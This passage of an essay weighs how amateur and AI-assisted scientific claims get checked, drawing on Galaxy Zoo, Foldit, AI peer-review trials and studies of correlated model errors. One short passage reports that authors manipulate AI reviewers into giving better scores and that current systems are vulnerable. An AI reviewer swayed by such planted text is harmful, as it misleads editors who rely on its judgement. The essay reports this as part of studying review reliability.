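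The excess appeared across users in general, so removing a few bad accounts wouldn't have fixed it. Land and colleagues found it because they controlled the images and could ask the same question in a form that should have reversed the answer. Volunteers also voted differently from month to month, so the team compared only votes from the same period.

In *Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008), Longo replied that the correction assumes the same bias for bright and faint galaxies, although people can see the direction of the arms more easily in bright ones. Land and colleagues had themselves called the correction rather crude and allowed for its uncertainty in their analysis. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) used a computer program to find the directions, and disputes that a biased selection of galaxies explains the asymmetry.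 But most of its galaxies lie in one half of the sky, and Land and colleagues point out that such partial coverage makes it hard to tell a special axis from a simple excess of one type. The mirror test shows that the volunteers' votes leaned one way, but it doesn't settle the cosmological question.

### Sharing the work with machines

The European space telescope Euclid should eventually show detailed shapes for about 100 million galaxies. All the Galaxy Zoo projects of the past 15 years covered at most about 2 million. Volunteers therefore now spend much of their effort training Zoobot, a family of neural networks that predict what share of volunteers would give each answer.

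*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9,976 volunteers gave 2.9 million answers about 114,000 galaxies for Euclid's first catalogue. The team asked for only five votes on most galaxies, instead of the usual 40, to train Zoobot on a wider variety of galaxies. Zoobot then classified about 380,000 galaxies, and the catalogue took weeks instead of years.

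To test Zoobot, the team collected 25 votes on each of 3,500 galaxies. Where more than 80% of volunteers agreed, Zoobot gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on every question, and over 99% of the time on seven of the thirteen. The average error in its predicted vote shares was usually within 10 percentage points. But because this test measures agreement with volunteers, Zoobot would still score well if it had learned a bias that they share. The catalogue also includes 184,395 smaller or fainter galaxies of a kind that volunteers never labelled, and Walmsley and colleagues make no claim about Zoobot's accuracy on these.

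Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, divided the work by difficulty. At least 40 volunteers looked at each of the first 16,671 images, and their answers trained the Zoobot model. For the next 30,676 images, the model was retrained every week on the latest votes, and it withdrew an image once it was 90% confident that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see any features in the galaxy. It withdrew 77.8% of these images early, mostly smooth galaxies that people find dull. The average number of votes per image fell from 40 to 14.

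Pearson and colleagues also found that they no longer needed to weight the volunteers' answers. In earlier projects a few people had pressed "star or artifact" hundreds of times, even though no career reward was at stake. That button took them straight to the next image, so they may have been trying to skip ahead or raise their totals with little effort. In the new version the button led to more questions, and the behaviour disappeared.

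Rare objects are harder to handle. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy, sometimes into arcs. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for these lenses among 68 million objects. Neural networks and random sampling narrowed the set to about 300,000, which volunteers classified more than 4.5 million times. Specialists then graded just over 30,000, leaving 15,000 good candidates.

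In this search, a volunteer's influence depended on how well they classified images with known answers, not on how often they agreed with other volunteers. For example, someone who had seen eight training lenses and recognised seven would score (1 + 7)/(2 + 8), or 80%. If they had also rejected all eight training non-lenses they saw, they would score 90% on those, so the system would expect them to call 10% of non-lenses lenses. Their "lens" vote would multiply the odds that an object is a lens by 80/10, or 8. The system started each object at a probability of 1 in 2,000. Three such votes would raise it to about 20%, and four to about 67%. A vote from someone with no record would have no effect. Holloway and colleagues treat the results as scores rather than real probabilities, partly because the training lenses were simulated. The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent,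 so several volunteers fooled by the same arc-shaped spiral arm could give that galaxy a high score.

Even here, specialists could check only a limited number of objects. That number was close to the number of detectable lenses, so the team had to set a strict threshold for passing objects on to them. The search found an estimated 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable ones together, and lost thousands of candidates at the last stage before expert grading. The specialists also disagreed, and the team had to adjust for optimistic and pessimistic graders. Measuring the light spectrum of each candidate would be a better check, but the results still rely on expert grades.

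### A score for every solution

Foldit can check a player's work without relying on other players' opinions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. This natural shape almost always has a lower energy than any alternative, so a program can estimate how good a proposed shape is by calculating its energy. Finding the right shape is much harder than checking one, because even a small protein can bend in about a thousand ways, and the bends all interact.

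The biochemist David Baker's laboratory had written a program called Rosetta to do the search, and volunteers ran it on their home computers. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some of them watched the screen saver and wrote in to say they could do better themselves. Those letters led to Foldit. Players pull, twist and rebuild a protein on screen, and their score is the Rosetta energy with the sign reversed. Koepnick and Haydon, who worked in the same laboratory, point out that players don't need to know the biochemistry because it is built into the game's software.

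*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and Treuille, 2010) tested Foldit players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. It compared the highest-scoring Foldit solution for each with Rosetta's best result from the same starting shapes. The players did better on five, about as well on three, and worse on two, although Rosetta's results for those two were also basically wrong.

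For one protein of 99 amino acids, the players' best model was on average 1.4 ångströms from the true positions, while Rosetta's was 4.5. (Neighbouring atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) The starting model had two strands swapped. To fix this, a player had to pull the protein apart and accept a much worse score for a while, and Rosetta tended to discard such intermediate shapes. Only 8% of players fixed the strands, but one of them got the highest score, so the scientists didn't have to read through the other 92%'s failed attempts.

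The score can also mislead, because a top score shows only that nobody submitted a better-scoring shape. On one of the ten proteins, the players' highest-scoring model was 10.6 ångströms from the true structure. Players do worst when they start from a straight chain.

AI programs such as AlphaFold have since taken over most prediction of this kind, and Foldit has moved towards designing new proteins.

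### From the score to the laboratory

In 2011, Foldit players helped solve the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Crystallographers work out a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and measuring the pattern of scattered waves. They need both the strength of each wave and its phase (how its peaks line up with those of the others), but the pattern records only the strength. They can borrow approximate phases from a model, but only if its shape is close enough to the protein's. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* mentions "countless attempts" that had failed for this protein.

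For *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease*, Khatib, DiMaio and Foldit Contenders Group (2011) asked Foldit players to produce models of the protein. One was good enough for the crystallographers to interpret their X-ray data and complete the structure. The data were an independent check on the model because the crystallographers had measured them without using it. A good model produces a map of the protein with details that the model itself didn't contain, while a badly wrong one produces a map that looks like noise and doesn't improve. According to the SWISS-MODEL (2011) database, the final structure has a resolution of 1.63 ångströms, which is nearly fine enough to separate neighbouring atoms.

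Players then began to design proteins that don't exist in nature. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* summarises the 2019 results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Models designed by players | More than 10 million |
| Top designs that the developers tested in the laboratory | 146 |
| Designs that folded properly | 56 |
| Designs with a structure solved by experiment | 4, all close to the players' models |

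The laboratory tested about one model in 68,000. Of these top designs, 62% failed to fold as intended, so the score alone could not show which would work. The 38% success rate was still high enough to make testing worthwhile, and the laboratory's workload depended on how many designs it chose to test, not on how many the players made.

Experts have to do more of the checking when the score is less reliable. In *Drugit*, Foldit's drug-design mode, players proposed several thousand small molecules that might attach to a particular human protein. Software and then an expert panel narrowed the list before chemists made a few of the molecules. One attached to the protein, and a crystal structure showed that it did so in the way the player had intended.

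Players can also check professionals' work. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a 2016 contest in which a team of players built a more accurate structure from X-ray data than trained crystallographers, undergraduates or automatic programs did. The researchers who ran the contest estimated that about 85% of published protein crystal structures contain noticeable errors. In a newer set of puzzles, players try to improve some of these structures, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reports success. I count this as added verification capacity because the players are correcting claims that scientists have already published.

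### Naturalists and expert identifiers

Two large biodiversity projects rely more on people with specialist knowledge. On iNaturalist, users post photographs of plants and animals, and other users suggest names. The site labels a record "research grade" if it has a date, a place and evidence such as a photograph, and if at least two people have identified the species and more than two-thirds of them agree.

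These votes are less independent than Galaxy Zoo's, because identifiers can see the names others have suggested. The site's image-recognition software also suggests names, so the person who posts a photograph and the person who confirms it may both follow the same wrong suggestion. For difficult groups such as small insects, the result depends on a few skilled identifiers, who can't keep up if the number of photographs grows much faster than their number does.

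On eBird, where birdwatchers submit lists of what they have seen, software flags species or counts that are unusual for the place and date. A volunteer reviewer who knows the area then checks the flagged records and can ask for a photograph or a description. Routine sightings therefore take little expert time, but a plausible mistake, such as confusing two common birds, can get through without review.

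Amateurs in such projects can still find something new. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) reports that biodiversity projects have led to the discovery of previously unknown species. But specialists have to examine and describe a possible new species, because an unusual photograph isn't enough to establish one.

### What the professionals supplied

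In Galaxy Zoo and Foldit, professionals chose the questions. They knew that someone wanted the answers and thought that amateurs could probably provide them. But an amateur who asks a chatbot for a new theory of the universe may get a well-written answer to a question that no specialist considers meaningful.

Both projects also fixed the form of the answer. A Galaxy Zoo volunteer pressed a button, and a Foldit player submitted a three-dimensional shape, so nobody had to work out what they were claiming or whether an argument changed its meaning halfway through. Galaxy Zoo volunteers could also tag odd objects in their own words on the site's discussion boards, but someone then had to follow them up.

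Professionals supplied the checks: the labelled test galaxies, the Rosetta energy calculation, the X-ray data and the laboratory tests. These took years of expert work, but each new answer then took little effort to check.

Finally, professionals wrote the papers. The contributions statement of Cooper and colleagues credits the authors with development and analysis, and more than 57,000 players with generating the data through feedback and play. The 2011 protease paper lists a group of players as an author, but its contributions statement credits named scientists with purifying the protein, processing the X-ray data, refining the structure and writing. The scientists could therefore catch a player's mistake before anyone published it.

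Each Galaxy Zoo vote is both a small claim about a galaxy and a check on other volunteers' votes on it. Doubling the number of volunteers doubles both the claims and the checking, so verification pressure doesn't rise, whereas it does when amateurs submit more papers.

Many amateurs using the same chatbot also cannot replace independent volunteers. If a thousand people ask one model whether a proof is right, their answers share the mistakes that model tends to make, so together they may contain little more information than one answer. The same concern applies to AI reviewers.

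### Which AI-assisted claims are similar

An amateur working with AI can sometimes produce a claim with the useful features of a Galaxy Zoo vote or a Foldit design, even though no professional organised the work.

| Amateur's claim | Fixed form? | Cheap check for every claim? | What is left for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a statement that experts have already written down | Yes | Yes, a proof checker | Very little |
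| Formal proof of the amateur's own statement | Yes | Yes, for the proof | Whether the statement means what the author says, and whether it matters |
| Explicit example, such as a counterexample | Usually | Often, by direct calculation | Whether it answers the original question |
| Protein design | Yes | A score, which can be wrong | Laboratory tests of the best few |
| Statistical finding from public data | Partly | Software can rerun the analysis | Whether the analysis supports the conclusion, and whether new data confirm it |
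| Ordinary written proof | No | No | Following the whole argument |
| General theory in words and equations | No | No | Working out what it predicts, then testing it |

The first three rows fit the analogy best, and one claim of this kind can be more important than a thousand galaxy votes. Anyone can check a counterexample by doing the calculation, so the person who found it doesn't need a reputation. Foldit worked in much the same way, because its score didn't depend on who the player was. How often amateurs' AI-assisted proofs are right is a separate question.

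Amateurs' protein designs can in theory be checked at scale, but somebody has to pay for the laboratory tests. In Foldit, the laboratory had its own reasons for testing the designs and could decide in advance to test 146. An independent designer with a high-scoring protein has to persuade a laboratory to test it, and hundreds of other people may have equally high scores from the same software. AI has made good scores easier to get, so laboratories need better ways to choose which designs to test.

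Statistical findings are the most likely to mislead people who hope to extend the Galaxy Zoo model, because their numbers and code look as easy to check as a Foldit score. Software can confirm that the code produces the numbers, but not that the analysis suits the question. If an analysis finds that people who take a vitamin live longer, the result may be reproducible and still reflect only that healthier people take vitamins. A Foldit design that exploited a weakness in the score could still fail in the laboratory, but people may act on a statistical finding before it faces any comparable test.

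Supporters of citizen science could reply that AI will help amateurs move their claims up the table. It can translate a written proof into formal language, or turn a vague idea into a prediction that a program can test. This would save reviewers a lot of work if journals and archives could require it. It would help least where the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet, as with most claims about medical treatments, because rewriting a claim can't replace a trial.

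## The view that AI can do the checking

Galaxy Zoo and Foldit could keep up with their volunteers' work because professionals had built the checks beforehand. Most research papers have no such check. Some researchers at Google expect AI models to check them, since AI can both write and read a paper in minutes.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe using Google's models on open problems in computer science, physics and economics. Like the pessimists, they expect claims to be produced faster than people can check them, and they conclude that researchers will have to adapt the tools that write papers to evaluate papers too. If that works, checking can keep up with the number of claims, because anyone who can afford a model to write a paper can also afford one to check it.

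### A flaw in a cryptography proof

Their best example is a preprint in which Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have built a kind of SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) that cryptographers had long wanted. A SNARG is a short certificate that the result of a long computation is right. With one, a phone could hand a heavy calculation to a cloud server and verify the answer quickly without trusting the server. The security of Guan and Yogev's SNARG was supposed to rest only on "learning with errors", a well-studied mathematical problem that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve.

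Woodruff and colleagues gave the preprint to an internal Google model. They warn that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces a superficial review or invented errors. They instead prompted the model to write a review, criticise it, revise it, criticise the revision and then write a final version. They also told it to flag every unproven assumption, and to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step.

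The final review identified a mismatch between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. The scheme used short digests of longer proofs. The definition required any two valid proofs that matched in the inspected part to produce identical digests for every random choice the procedure could make, but the construction guaranteed this only for almost every choice. An honest user would practically never hit a bad choice, but an attacker could search for one and use it to forge a certificate for a false statement.

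Two outside cryptographers confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem, though they said the model's review also included less relevant points. Guan and Yogev agreed, and added a note in red about the gap to their preprint. The case is good evidence that a model can find a deep error that human readers had missed, but one success doesn't show how often models catch such errors. It also took specialists to confirm the flaw, and an amateur with the same review would probably have struggled to tell the fatal objection from the others.

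### Searching mathematics papers for counterexamples

Some objections are much easier to confirm. In another of Google's case studies, a researcher gave the model a paper and asked it to solve an open question from the paper. The model chose a 2015 conjecture about an algorithm that assigns items to bidders as the items arrive, and built an example with three items and two bidders. The conjecture implies that a certain total in this example is at most 20.3, but the total is about 20.43. A reader can confirm that the conjecture is false by working through the six possible orders of the items.

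In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, reported a search of this kind across hundreds of papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician who worked on the study, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples to them. The team then had each counterexample checked and graded by severity.

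| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the theorem as written has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Major errors fell from about 6% of papers to 1.5%, which is only two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, especially as the share of papers with no counterexample also rose a lot.

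Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Colleagues have told him they do this. But he says errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI.

The second explanation doesn't seem to be enough by itself. If AI had written the arguments in 30% of the newer papers, and the model had missed every error in them, the share of papers with a detected major error would have fallen to about 4.2%, not 1.5%, and the share with no counterexample would have risen to 55%, not 61%. The rest of the fall would have to come from widespread undisclosed AI use or from chance, and with only 137 papers, chance could account for a fair amount of it.

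The search also can't find every kind of mistake. A true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample, so the search would count it as clean. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to check a paper he had published in 2023. It found a mistake in one of the proofs, but according to its reply the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had found the same mistake a few months earlier.

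Castillo-Ramirez has used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his field. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and when he checked, all five were real. He could confirm a flagged mistake in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### An AI review for every paper

In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI, a large AI conference, used AI to review every main-track paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. If a human review takes six expert hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, reviewing each of those papers once would take about 138,000 hours.

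The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Each AI review was clearly labelled as AI-generated and gave no score. It appeared alongside at least two human reviews and didn't replace any of them.

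In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and the people overseeing the reviews rated AI and human reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. AI reviews did better on six, with their biggest lead (0.67 points) in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

These averages include only people who chose to respond, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Authors may also find an AI review without a score less threatening than a human review that recommends rejection. Among reviewers and those overseeing them, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

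Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of these, but only 45% appeared in the final review. In the survey's written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance badly. An amateur's claim often raises those questions, because a correct result may be one that specialists already know.

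The pilot showed that AI reviews can find many additional errors for very little money. It didn't show that they save reviewers time, and some respondents complained that the long AI reviews gave them more to read.

### Feedback on the reviews themselves

A year earlier, another conference had used AI to improve human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. An AI system read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It privately suggested changes where comments were vague, rude or already answered in the paper, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

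Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had picked these cases from reviews where the reviewers adopted most of the suggestions. In the feedback group, 32.3% of papers were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

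Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that AI feedback gets reviewers to revise their reviews. The trial didn't measure whether they caught more errors, and the system wasn't designed to help with that. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific. It rarely pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. To test whether AI helps reviewers find errors, researchers would need to use papers with known errors and count how many the reviewers found with and without help.

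### Reviews from reviewers' own chatbots

Many reviewers have used AI without waiting for official systems. Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which about half of some 1,600 scientists said they had used AI to help with peer review.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated how many reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. His company, Pangram, sells software that detects AI-written text. The software labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. It gave none of the reviews from 2022, when hardly any reviewer could have used a chatbot, the fully AI-generated label, so it probably rarely mislabels human-written reviews this way. But the label describes only the text, so it may also cover reviewers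 who read the paper themselves and had a chatbot write the review.

Emi doubts that this explains most cases, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Fully AI-generated reviews averaged 4.4 and fully human ones about 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). He argues that the averages should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions. The difference isn't conclusive, since reviewers who rely on chatbots may be more generous or may have received different papers.

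ICLR responded by requiring reviewers to disclose their use of a language model and holding them responsible for what it writes. The International Conference on Machine Learning went further in 2026, when its organisers used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 submissions.

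Baumann and colleagues also used Pangram's data to compare how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71% of the time. But the human scores probably influenced the acceptance decisions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human reviewers judged the papers better.

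AAAI's official AI review was added to the human ones, but an ICLR reviewer who secretly pasted in a chatbot's answer replaced a human review with it. An editor with three reviews of a paper may then have only two people's opinions without knowing it.

### Reviews that sound expert

An editor can't easily tell from a review's text whether the reviewer tested anything, and a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives an extreme case. It planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems, including two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing, one of them on about 79,000 real conference reviews. These two found less than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for.

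Larger models do much better, but they also produce a lot of text that would fit any paper. Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. Reviews by Anthropic's Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A question like that sounds thoughtful, but a model can generate it without understanding the method.

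Tools help when they force the model to do the check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude found 79% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers when it only read them and 91% when it could also write and run code, though chance could explain part of the difference. Models were much worse at detecting when a paper misdescribed work it cited. In astrophysics, the only system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers was built by the benchmark's own team. It found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, where the models' training seemed to have already covered the literature.

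Authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers into giving better scores. Baumann and colleagues report that current systems are vulnerable, as does Ananya (2026) in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Emi passes on an argument by the economist Alex Imas that judging an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper yourself, in which case AI reviews wouldn't save experts any time. That is a good argument against trusting an AI review that praises a paper or gives it a 7 out of 10. It is much weaker when the review raises a specific objection. Castillo-Ramirez needed only minutes to check each flag, because a flag such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for *n* = 2" identifies exactly what to look at.

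He therefore proposes that journals run an AI check when a paper arrives and ask referees to examine any concrete objections it raises. A paper that drew no objections would not be certified. Used this way, an unreliable AI reviewer would waste some of the referees' time with false alarms but would not approve any papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, and mathematical objections were the main source of false alarms.

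### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, and this objection is harder to answer. A second copy of a model may miss an error for the same reason the first copy made it. Woodruff and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they asked a model to prove a false conjecture, and it often tried to bridge the gaps with confident, vague arguments. They recommend asking a model to "prove or refute" a statement instead. An amateur who asks a chatbot to support a favourite theory, and then asks whether the theory holds up, may get encouragement both times.

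Shared mistakes matter more when authors check their papers before submitting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and authors use a model that finds 70 of them and fix those. If the journal then runs the same model and it misses the same errors, all 1,000 papers look clean, although 30 are still wrong. A reviewer who also finds 70% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the model's, would catch about 21 of those 30. In practice, a second run of the same model would probably find a few, because its answers vary between runs.

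The same reasoning applies to the MathArena result. If authors are running similar models before they post, the low rate in the newer papers shows that they have removed the errors such models can find, but it is much weaker evidence of how many other errors remain.

Authors and journals could use models from different companies, but those models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on benchmark questions and found that when two were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models were also more alike in their mistakes, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. But a benchmark question is much simpler than a paper, and the models in that study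 are now old.

A second reviewer can still help if it shares only some of the first one's mistakes, though it helps less as the overlap grows. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors, so that one alone misses 40%. Two reviewers would both miss 16% of errors if their misses were independent, about 21% if the misses had a correlation of 0.2, and about 28% if the correlation were 0.5.

Two reviewers can also miss the same errors because those errors are hard to spot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Human reviewers share blind spots too, since many learned the same methods from the same textbooks. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. If human reviewers catch different errors than AI reviewers do, adding even a less accurate human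 to a panel of AI reviewers could help. However, scores measure overall opinions, so these correlations don't show who missed which error.

A better reply is to use checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. Confident prose around a table doesn't affect a program that recalculates its total, and a formal proof checker rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. A model may still mistranslate the claim into a form the program can check, so some of the risk remains.

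### How to measure the overlap

Planted errors can't show how far AI authors and reviewers share blind spots, because a model plants an error by changing something that was right. Researchers need errors that models make while trying to be correct. To collect them, they could ask several models and some human specialists to write proofs and analyses on the same problems. They would then need to identify the wrong ones without relying on a model's judgement, for example through counterexamples, formal proofs or new data.

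Each model, and a separate group of specialists, would then review everything, and the researchers would compare how often each reviewer missed each author's errors. Suppose model A misses 30% of the errors in human work and 60% of those in its own. That could mean that it overlooks the same kinds of errors when reviewing as when writing, or only that its errors are subtler than people's. If specialists and models from other companies also missed 60% of model A's errors, subtlety would explain the result. If they missed only 30%, model A would be a poor judge of its own work, and a journal would do better to pick a different reviewer.

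A smaller version could start with the 137 newer papers in the MathArena study. Researchers could run models from other companies on them, have specialists read a random sample in full, and ask the authors which papers had already had an AI check. If the specialists found major errors in about 6% of the papers they read, the fall to 1.5% would mostly reflect errors that GPT-6.1 Sol misses. If they found almost none, the authors' own checks would be the better explanation. A sample of 137 is small for telling those rates apart, so adding papers from later months would help.

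## The view that sorting should come after publication

AI reviewers would mostly help editors decide what to publish. Some philosophers and publishers think authors should instead post their work publicly when they consider it ready, and that reviewers and journals should sort it afterward.

The argument has three premises. The first is that review before publication has never done much to make science reliable. The second is that scientists find out later which claims are right, by using, criticising and trying to replicate them. The third is that a large volume of weak papers does harm only if it stops readers from finding the good ones.

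The philosophers of science Heesen and Bright make the fullest case for this view in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021). They want authors to publish on an archive like arXiv and update their papers in response to comments, and journals to become curated collections of papers that have already appeared. They judge the change only by how efficiently scientists would produce knowledge. Scientists would share results sooner and would read papers they chose instead of ones editors sent them to review. Libraries would also save money. They cite estimates of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article and $10 to keep one on arXiv.

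For each effect of the change, Heesen and Bright ask whether present evidence favours keeping review before publication or abolishing it. They find nothing that clearly favours keeping it, so they conclude that nobody needs to weigh the effects against each other. But this method counts an unmeasured effect as a tie, however much harm it might do. They acknowledge this and call for research on the effects that worry them most.

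### What reviewers miss

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that planted errors in papers. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. According to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), the reviewers found a median of two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

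The BMJ's later trial with 607 reviewers had a similar result. The reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper and 33% in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*).

These counts make reviewers look worse than they are. One reviewer in a BMJ experiment later told Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. That review would have scored only three, but it could have been enough for an editor to reject the paper. The trials also scored each reviewer alone, while journals usually ask two or three. If each reviewer independently found 29% of the errors, three would together find 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' test papers, the error reviewers caught most often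 was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, later ran a similar test on eleven AI systems, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst 30, and all eleven together 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. The errors differ from the BMJ's, and Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the scores don't show that AI reviews better than people. But the best system cost about 30 cents a paper, so readers could run such a check after publication and repeat it when better models came out.

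Published papers also contain many errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. People examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flag that the checker considered potentially substantive. Bianchi and colleagues didn't run the checker on rejected papers or first drafts, so the study doesn't measure how many errors reviewers kept out of publication.

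Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had ever tested peer review against a placebo, such as editors publishing what they wanted and leaving readers to correct it in the letters pages. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, still describes the causal evidence as limited. The experiments show that a reviewer misses most errors, but they don't show that papers would be just as good without review, because authors may take more care when they expect reviewers. Heesen and Bright reply that reviewers almost never detect fraud, so review will stop deterring it once people learn this, but their reply doesn't cover ordinary carelessness.

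### How often two committees agree

Heesen and Bright also argue that if reviewers could recognise merit, they would agree with each other more. The two NeurIPS experiments tested reviewers' agreement by having separate committees judge the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

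| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with an expected 35% if they had accepted the same number of papers at random. A paper one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, while a paper one committee rejected had a 15% chance. Acceptance is therefore informative, though much less so than most authors assume.

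The two committees agreed less about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", and only three were on both lists. A conference that keeps the same number of places while submissions grow has to become more selective, so its choices will probably become more arbitrary even if its reviewers are as good as before.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They also counted citations seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, not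 correctness, and the scores of accepted papers lie close together, which makes any correlation harder to see. Even so, an editor needs a filter that removes poor papers when the extra submissions are mostly poor, so this result counts against the first premise.

### Checking after publication

To support the second premise, Heesen and Bright distinguish two kinds of credit. A scientist earns short-run credit by getting a paper into a journal, which depends on an editor and up to three reviewers. Long-run credit, such as citations, prizes and a place in textbooks, depends on the whole field and accumulates over years. They think long-run credit tracks a paper's value better. They point to parts of mathematics and physics, where posting a paper on arXiv already counts as publishing it and journal review is almost an afterthought. Those fields still function, though Heesen and Bright know of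 no detailed study comparing them with others.

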